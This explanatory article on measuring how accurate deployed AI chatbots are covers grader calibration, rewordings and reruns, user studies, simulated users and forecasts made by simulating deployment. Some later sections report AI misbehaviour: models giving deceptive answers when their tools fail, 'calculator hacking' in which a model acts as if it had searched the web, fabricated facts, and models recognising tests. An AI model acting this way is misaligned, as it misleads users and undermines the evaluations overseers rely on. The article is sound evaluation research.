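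Divekar and Majumder got more encouraging results in a test on public data, where they knew the true relevance. With 30 human-graded queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 3,000 queries graded by Sonnet reduced it to 3.67, about what 44 human-graded queries would achieve. Using 60,000 machine-graded queries brought no clear further gain, though the paper gives that standard error as 3.50 in one table and 4.45 in another. They conclude that, beyond about 100 machine grades for each human one, money is better spent on more human grades.

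### When the corrections fail

The correction formula assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation set as in production. If they are, the validation set can contain a far higher share of failures than production does. Prediction-powered inference needs a sample of human-graded answers from the same pool as the machine-graded ones.

Suppose an evaluator validates the grader on a hard set in which 30% of answers fail. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it flags 27.5% of the set. In production it flags 10% of answers, and the formula correctly gives a failure rate of 6.7%. Prediction-powered inference overestimates the rate, giving $10+30-27.5=12.5\%$ with $\lambda=1$ and 21.3% with $\lambda=0.5$. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the formula for this reason.

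But the grader's accuracy often changes too. It may do well on settled facts and badly on last week's news, where a search returns little. If its specificity is 0.95 on the validation set but 0.92 in production, an evaluator who sees 10% flagged will report 6.7% when the true rate is 2.8%. Reweighting the validation answers can help. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tests whether a grader's calibration carries over to another subject area, gives the same two conditions for this as for reweighting queries. The validation answers must cover the full target, and the rates for similar items must be unchanged.

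A machine grader's accuracy can also change from one model to the next, even on the same queries. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model may write in a different style or at greater length, which may affect the grades. It recommends having people grade some of each new model's answers and checking whether the calibrated machine grades match the human grades on average. If they don't, the evaluator should recalibrate or make no claim about the model's absolute accuracy.

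Fiedler shows how badly a comparison can go wrong otherwise. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he could check the estimates. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
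| Formula, one validation set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate validation sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate validation sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) than Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38). When both models share one validation set, the formula divides the raw gap by a single $J$, so it can enlarge a gap that favors the wrong model but never reverse it. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the table. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better model with any confidence, but its interval excludes the true lead.

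On mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, Fiedler found no clear difference in how accurately Mistral Large graded their answers, but the formula with a shared validation set still placed Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the grader's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with intervals, and say whether the models shared a validation set. If the grader is poor, he advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

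All these methods treat human grades as the truth. If OpenAI is right that people overlook errors its grader finds, the methods will correct towards the wrong number. For example, if 6.7% of answers fail but people notice only three quarters of the failures, prediction-powered inference will converge on 5.0%, however many answers people grade. One remedy is to have another person resolve each disagreement between human and machine, seeing the evidence from both but not which one gave which verdict. That person should also check some of the answers on which they agree, because people and models can share the same misconception. This makes each human grade more expensive, but a single quick judgement may not be good enough. FactBench's two annotators disagreed on 14% of claims, a larger share than OpenAI's grader found wrong for any of the four models in OpenAI's chart.

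## Testing rewordings, repeated runs and real conversations

Because careful grading is expensive, evaluators often grade only one answer per query. That is enough to estimate a success rate, but it doesn't show whether someone who asked again or reworded the question would get the same answer.

One hypothetical system, A, always answers the same 90% of queries correctly and always fails on the other 10%. Another, B, has a 90% chance of answering any query correctly each time someone asks it.

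| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Queries with all five runs right | 90% | 59% |
| Queries with all five runs wrong | 10% | 0.001% |
| Queries with at least three of five runs right | 90% | 99.1% |
| Queries where two runs get different grades | 0% | 18% |

The 59% is $0.9^5$. A user who doubts one of B's answers can ask again, and a different answer is a sign that the first may be wrong. Asking A again just repeats the mistake. But A's developer can look for what the failing queries have in common and warn users about them, whereas B's errors can occur on any query. If 10,000 people ask the same question, B gives about 1,000 of them a wrong answer, while A gives a wrong answer to all of them or to none.

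### Splitting the variance between queries, wordings and runs

To find out where a real model lies between A and B, an evaluator can take a random part of the main sample, say 200 queries, and write three rewordings of each. Running each of the four wordings three times gives 2,400 answers to grade.

Let $p_{qw}$ be the chance that the model answers wording $w$ of query $q$ acceptably, and $p_q$ the average of that chance over the query's wordings. If the success rate is $R$, the variance of a single score splits into three parts:

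$$R(1-R)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_q)}_{\sigma_q^2\ \text{(queries)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_{qw}\mid q)\right]}_{\sigma_w^2\ \text{(wordings)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_{qw}(1-p_{qw})\right]}_{\sigma_r^2\ \text{(runs)}}.$$

The total is 0.09 for both invented systems. All of A's variance is between queries, and all of B's is between runs.

The evaluator can estimate the parts of the variance by comparing pairs of answers. Let $d_r$ be the share of pairs that get different grades when both answers respond to the same wording, and $d_w$ the share when they respond to different wordings of the same query. Then $\sigma_r^2=d_r/2$ and $\sigma_w^2=(d_w-d_r)/2$, and the rest of the variance is between queries. Suppose a model has a success rate of 90%, with $d_r$ at 5% and $d_w$ at 8%. Its variance is 0.025 between runs, 0.015 between wordings and 0.05 between queries.

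These figures show where extra grading would help. With $n_q$ queries, $n_w$ wordings of each and $n_r$ runs of each wording, the variance of the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_q n_w}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_q n_w n_r}.$$

For the invented model, 1,000 graded answers give:

| Queries | Wordings of each | Runs of each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
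| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1.70 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1.87 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 points |

Adding a new query reduces all three terms, so it is the best use of extra budget for estimating the success rate precisely. Adding a new wording of an existing query is next best, and repeating the same wording helps least. Measuring consistency still requires rewordings and repeated runs, but only for part of the sample.

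The advice changes somewhat if each new query is expensive, for example because a grader has to research the true answer. Let $c_q$ be the cost of preparing a query, $c_a$ the cost of grading one answer to it, and suppose each answer is to a fresh wording. The best number of answers per query is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_q^2}}.$$

If research takes 20 minutes and grading takes two, this comes to about three answers per query for the invented model. Grading three answers per query instead of one lowers the variance by about 17% for the same total time.

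Measurements on real models suggest that repeated runs alone have limited value. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that, on a set of programming tasks, differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in scores, depending on the model. Even unlimited reruns of the same tasks would therefore have lowered the variance of those models' average scores by only 5% to 41%.

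A model's overall score can also stay stable while its individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), three models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered a full set of questions five times under several prompts. Under any one prompt, a model's overall accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The paper treats this as evidence of stable behaviour. But system B's score on 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation between runs of only 0.95 points, even though it would get 41% of the questions wrong at least once in five runs.

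*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more queries, wordings and runs doesn't remove the variation caused by the choice of scoring method or temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. It recommends showing how the result changes under other choices.

### Finding rewordings that people would use

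A random sample of real queries already contains users' spelling errors and vague phrasing, so the evaluator doesn't need to add any to estimate the success rate. Rewordings are for measuring consistency or making a curated question set more like real use.

The best place to find different wordings of a question is a log in which several people have asked it. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered large public chat collections down to about 11,000 health conversations containing 25,000 user messages. An evaluator could search these for questions that several people asked. Another way is to describe a situation to a panel and let each member ask about it in their own words. The description should avoid the words of the expected question, or people will copy them.

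Some changes of wording also change the right answer. Spelling errors usually don't. But if someone asks "what's the deadline?" without naming the visa, the model may need to ask which one they mean. If someone asks why a living actor died, a good answer has to correct the premise. Translation can matter too, because someone who asks for the ambulance number in Polish may want the number for Poland. *Hidden Measurement Error* counts two prompts as variants only if the task stays the same. By that rule, a query with missing context or a false premise is a separate query with its own right answer, and the evaluator should use real traffic to estimate how often it occurs.

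Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much changes of wording affect recent models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. In the table, each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind on each benchmark, averaged over the six:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
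| Typos, extra spaces, joined or split words and similar | −6.5 points | −9.3 points |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | −1.6 points | −4.8 points |
| Paraphrases written by GPT-4o | −0.4 points | −5.7 points |

Ordinary typing errors probably lower scores by less than the top row shows, because that row gives the worst change on each benchmark. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by roughly 2%. Letting Claude reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss from typos, missing small words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

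GPT-4o's paraphrases barely lowered Claude's scores. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really handle paraphrases better, or that a model may tidy the language when it paraphrases a question and so make it easier. If the tidying is the reason, evaluators who use a model to reword questions will overestimate how well a system handles questions as people word them.

The altered wordings accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in scores for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open models. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once and could not separate the effect of the wording from chance. Their tests also used multiple-choice questions, and a typo may have a different effect when the user wants a written answer.

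There is less evidence about other languages. In Miller's results on MGSM's mathematics problems, success in one language only weakly predicted success in another, but newer models may be more consistent.

Misleading context can have a large effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or sex. When family or friends in a case played down the symptoms, advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The researchers collected only one response for each combination of case and condition, 960 in total, so chance may explain some of the differences between versions of any single case.

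However, clinicians don't write like patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in a constrained format like that test's and as natural messages from a patient. It also included a closer replication of the test. It concludes that the format affects the measured failure rate, but rejects the simple claim that natural conversation fixes the failures.

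Exam cases rewritten in the first person can still contain wording that few people would type. For example, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests whether models adopt a patient's mistaken diagnosis, acknowledges that some of its simulated patients hold beliefs such as "Chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula".

In a Penn State study described in Deccan Herald's *AI Symptom Checker Risks*, 34 staff and students wrote 212 health prompts and submitted them with answers from models such as GPT-4o. Of these answers, 76.2% were accurate. Answers were more accurate when prompts were very specific or 60 to 250 characters long. This doesn't prove that rewriting a vague prompt would improve its answer, because people may write more specifically about conditions that are easier to identify. Participants were also competing for prizes for the most accurate answers and for the one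 most likely to cause harm, so the 76.2% doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper on a test that combines rewordings with repeated runs. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants.

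The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated runs, they passed 85.8% of families on average, and individual models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a lenient version of the measure, which credits success in any of several attempts.

Some of the drop would occur even if errors were random, since more questions give more chances for an error. If passing a family takes four correct runs of each variant, or 16 right answers, a model like system B with a 97% success rate would pass only 61% of families ($0.97^{16}$). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated on a minority of questions. They are less predictable than system A but much more predictable than system B.

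These percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions where a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd.

The test also has limited relevance to factual queries. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. An evaluator could apply the same method to a random sample of users' factual questions, counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every wording and every run.

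### Whether users end up correctly informed

A consistent, correct answer can still leave a user misinformed. The best evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Each person had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind the choice.

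Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web), and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 responses.

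The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. But people using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people with models and was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models. At that ratio, if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

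The conversations show where information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Scores fell by about 26 points on average from the first row to the second, often because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

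Models also misread messages. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A single answer to each participant can't show whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

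At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7% were correct, so people picked the right suggestion only slightly more often than they would have by choosing at random.

This gives two different quantities to measure. Let $a$ be the chance that the conversation contains the right information, $u$ the chance that the user ends up with it in that case, and $b$ the chance that the user gets there without it. Then

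$$P(\text{correctly informed})=a\,u+(1-a)\,b.$$

In this experiment $a$ was about 0.69, so $u$ was at most about 0.5, even if nobody found a relevant condition without the model's help. A grader who looked only for a relevant condition would score the models at 95% on the written scenarios and 69% on the conversations, while the people using them succeeded about a third of the time. To measure how often users succeed, an evaluator has to ask them what they concluded. The evaluator also needs a control group, because some people would have reached the right conclusion without the model.

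Users may not notice the problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some models' answers to patient-style questions as clearly more accurate than others', while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably and similarly. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for asking people what they learned.

The size of the gap may be overstated. Bean and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which rewards long lists. A model asked for every relevant condition may well name more than the participants' average of 1.33. The choice of a course of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap on that measure was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant. The participants also had no real symptoms. A person with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff,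 and has more reason to keep asking.

The models were from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication with newer ones as of early December 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them would do better too. Researchers can't find that out by testing the models without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, though all three made major safety errors. A better model could help by prompting users for missing symptoms and indicating which of its suggestions is most likely.

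The gap is probably much smaller for a question like "when did the bridge open?", where the user has little to leave out and only one date to remember. It probably matters most when users don't know which details are relevant or have to choose among several possible answers.

The experiment also produced a dataset of 1,800 naturally worded conversations, or 180 per scenario (*How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, 2026). A developer could give a new model the opening messages and measure how much its advice varies from person to person, though replaying a conversation can't show how those people would have reacted to the new answers.

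### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. For each scenario, they told it to act as someone without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario would mostly have been split.

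The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios cause trouble, which it could still have done if its success rates had been too high by a constant amount. For the course of action, when a scenario's success rate was ten points higher among simulated patients, it was only about two to three points higher among real people. For naming conditions, the two rates were unrelated.

A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can easily pass on every symptom. Telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge, so it may recognise the right condition in a list of suggestions when a real person wouldn't. And if one model plays every patient, the patients will tend to behave alike.

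The same problems appear outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real customers of an automated customer-service agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real people and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers were wordy and uniformly polite, gave all the relevant information at the start, and cooperated even when the agent made mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on writing and programming tasks and also found that they behaved very differently from real users.

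Models can be too consistent to stand in for people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of the same questions about values. People gave consistent answers about 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. The questions were about opinions rather than facts, but a model this consistent is unlikely to reproduce the range of ways people describe the same problem.

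Training a simulator on real users' messages may help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on the users' messages in WildChat. UserLM writes more realistic messages than a chatbot told to play a user, but realistic messages don't guarantee a realistic success rate. Before relying on any simulator, an evaluator should have people complete some of the same tasks and compare the simulated success rates with theirs task by task, as Bean and colleagues did.

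## Reproducing the deployed system and checking the forecast

People send their questions to a product, and the language model is only one part of it. In ChatGPT, for example, other software may choose which model answers, search the web, add hidden instructions or block a finished reply. An evaluator who sends perfectly representative queries to the model alone can therefore still get the wrong success rate for the product.

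### What has to match besides the queries

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. According to OpenAI, smaller "mini" versions replaced them once a user reached a usage limit. On ChatGPT-like prompts, the slower model made major errors in 4.8% of responses and the fast one in 11.6%. If a quarter of messages went to the slower model (an invented share), the weighted average would be 9.9%. But each model's rate was measured on the full range of prompts, while the router sends harder questions to the slower model. The product's error rate could therefore be above or below 9.9%, so the evaluator has to let the real router choose the model.

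The system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, can change one model's behavior much more than another's. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks where they could do damage, for example by making a purchase nobody had approved. The default instructions about when to ask for approval reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. An instruction to search before answering questions about current events could affect factual error rates just as unevenly.

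Search roughly halved GPT-5.2's error rate on real ChatGPT queries, so the test system needs the same search tool as the deployed system. The tool should also fail as often as it does in production, because models can differ in how often they give deceptive responses when it fails. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%.

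OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without ChatGPT's filters because it wants to know how the model itself behaves. Measuring how often users get correct answers requires keeping the filters on. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for previous models. They can also interfere with legitimate users' requests, which those users can retry on a less capable model. A network administrator's factual question might therefore get no answer, or an answer from a different model.

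The model also needs the earlier turns, any files the user uploaded, and the right date and place. If an evaluator takes a question from March, such as "Is the rail strike still on?", and replays it in June, a live search will return pages that didn't exist in March. The evaluator can either save the search results when the user asks the question, or replay the question within a day or so and grade the answer by the facts on the day of the replay. A question about Sunday opening hours also needs the user's country, because a search from a test server abroad may return the wrong shops.

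Even developers get such details wrong. Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

### How deployment simulation works

The most thorough published attempt to reproduce a deployed chatbot and then check the resulting forecast is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Call the current model $Y$ and the new one $X$. The procedure has five steps:

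1. OpenAI's researchers sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with $Y$. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. The new model, $X$, writes the next response in an environment as close to production as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and freeze a grader prompt for each one. The share of responses that a grader flags, $r(X\to Y)$, is the forecast.
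5. After release, they run the same graders on real responses from $X$ and compare the forecast with the production rate, $r(X)$. For GPT-5.4, they used responses from between 7 and 21 days after release.

Each simulation covers a single response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The method forecasts misbehaviour rather than accuracy. Eleven of its 20 categories cover prohibited or harmful content, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty or evasion. The category closest to factual accuracy, "Fabricated facts", excludes honest mistakes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggests that the technique could work for any property of a deployed model, but OpenAI has not published an extension to ordinary factual errors. For GPT-6 Astra, it published simulation results only for its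 own employees' coding work.

The extension would also need different graders, because a grader can usually recognise harassment by reading the conversation but needs outside evidence to recognise a wrong date.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When prohibited content changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for prompts selected because earlier models had failed on them. Three of the simulation's five extra successes concern extremist content. The selected prompts had produced no extremist responses from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the paper counts as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the selected prompts in 9 of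 14, so neither was much better than chance.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones, but for GPT-5.4 they were only about as accurate as assuming no change from GPT-5.2. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both. The no-change forecast does well because rates differ greatly between categories, from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and many change little from one model to the next.

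OpenAI's researchers had publicly registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat "no change". If the forecast rate is $p$ and the observed rate is $k$, the score for a category is

$$-\left[k\ln p+(1-k)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p$-value 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim. A few categories show why:

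| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in production (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The score gives most weight to common categories. The simulation did extremely well on lying about tools but almost as badly on fabricated facts. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth. The simulation would have scored best overall without this category, but that is little reassurance for forecasting factual accuracy, because fabricated facts is the category closest to it.

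In the paper, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one of them.

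The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the software and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking at them, they found two mistakes, including a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7 and made "no change" look much worse than it was. Neither the March forecasts nor the corrected final ones beat "no change". The simulation's advantage over the selected prompts had a $p$-value of 0.13 for the March forecasts and 0.047 in the final analysis. The paper doesn't treat the second value as confirmation because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the results.

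### Why the forecasts missed

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own deployment and had it write the last response again. This gives a third rate, $r(X\to X)$, which splits the error in two:

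$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{changed queries}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The first factor compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations. The second compares the test environment with production. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking suffered most, probably because it depends on how the browser tool behaves.

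Factual answers that rely on search can have the same problem. OpenAI's work on coding agents suggests a remedy. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and a judge tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, once the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. For factual questions, the equivalent resources would be the search results and web pages that the original model received.

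An evaluator can't calculate $r(X\to X)$ before release, but can run the same check on the current model. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5.6 card by having GPT-5.5 answer its own production conversations again. The median difference from the real rates was 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the environment, so the full forecast error could be larger. For a model that gets 5% of factual queries wrong, a 1.5-fold error would mean a forecast of 3.3% or 7.5%.

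If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the evaluator can cancel the distortion:

$$\hat r(X)=r(Y)\times\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(Y\to Y)}.$$

OpenAI uses this idea when it compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's production rates. The earlier paper's figures allow a rough test of the correction on nine kinds of prohibited content. For GPT-5.4, the correction would have lowered the median error from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold, compared with 1.35-fold for a forecast of no change. But the correction would have improved only four of the nine forecasts and made four worse.

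The GPT-5.6 card doesn't report how the previous card's forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out. OpenAI says it had changed its simulation software so much that GPT-5.5's production rates were no longer comparable with those forecasts, and that it will prioritize such checks in future. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old software and its graders running until it has scored the last forecast.

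### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. To see how recognisable the simulations were, OpenAI's researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read what the model had written and done, then judge whether it came from ordinary use or a test.

| Source | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

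The detector seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in production mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

By the detector's labels, simulated conversations were thus as natural as real ones. The study didn't examine whether GPT-5.2 answers factual questions differently when they look like test items. Being able to recognise a test when asked also doesn't mean that a model thinks about being tested while answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the detector labelled 99.9% of cases as tests, but GPT-5.2 discussed grading or oversight in its reasoning in only 1.5%.

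A model that recognises a test still can't produce a fact it doesn't know, but it might guess where it would normally admit uncertainty, or check its answer more carefully. Models don't necessarily do better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded obeyed warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. An evaluator could study the effect on factual answers by asking for the same fact in SimpleQA's style and in the middle of a real conversation, then comparing errors and abstentions, though the change in wording might account for some of the difference.

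Simulations may also become easier for models to recognise. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap between the original and simulated rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task is real. For a factual question, a search result dated three months after the user's message could also reveal one.

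### Changes after release

A forecast can also fail because the world or the users change. OpenAI's researchers compared how much each misbehaviour rate varied within one model's deployment with how much it changed when a new model arrived. At the median, the variation within a deployment was larger, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts.

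The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to smooth out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts. This seems even more relevant to factual questions, since many of them change with the news. A model without search also becomes less accurate over time on subjects such as who holds an office, even if users keep asking the same questions.

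Users also adapt to a new model. In an invented example, the model answers 97% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, and 10% of the recorded queries are hard, so the forecast success rate is 94.3%. Users then notice that the model handles hard questions better than the old one did, and they ask more of them. When hard questions reach 20% of queries, the success rate is 91.6%, even though the forecast was exactly right for the recorded queries.

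Simulation can't capture how people would reply to the new model, because they wrote the recorded messages in reply to the old one. The conversation also contains the old model's answers. If one of them gave a false date, the new model may repeat it, even though it might have given the right date from the start in a real conversation.

### Staged releases and continuous sampling

Only live use shows how people respond to a new model. In a staged release with random assignment, often called an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups ask questions during the same weeks, so any difference between them that is too large to be chance must be due to the new model. Part of that difference may arise because the new model changes what people ask.

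| | Offline test or simulation | Staged release with random assignment | Continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | During the rollout | For as long as the product runs |
| Who receives the wrong answers | Nobody | Some users | All users |
| Source of queries | A fixed set or old conversations | People using each model | People using the current model |
| Comparison between models | On identical queries | Between similar groups of users | Between different periods |
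| Main weakness | Unfaithful environment, outdated queries | Needs many graded answers | Can't separate the model's effect from other changes |

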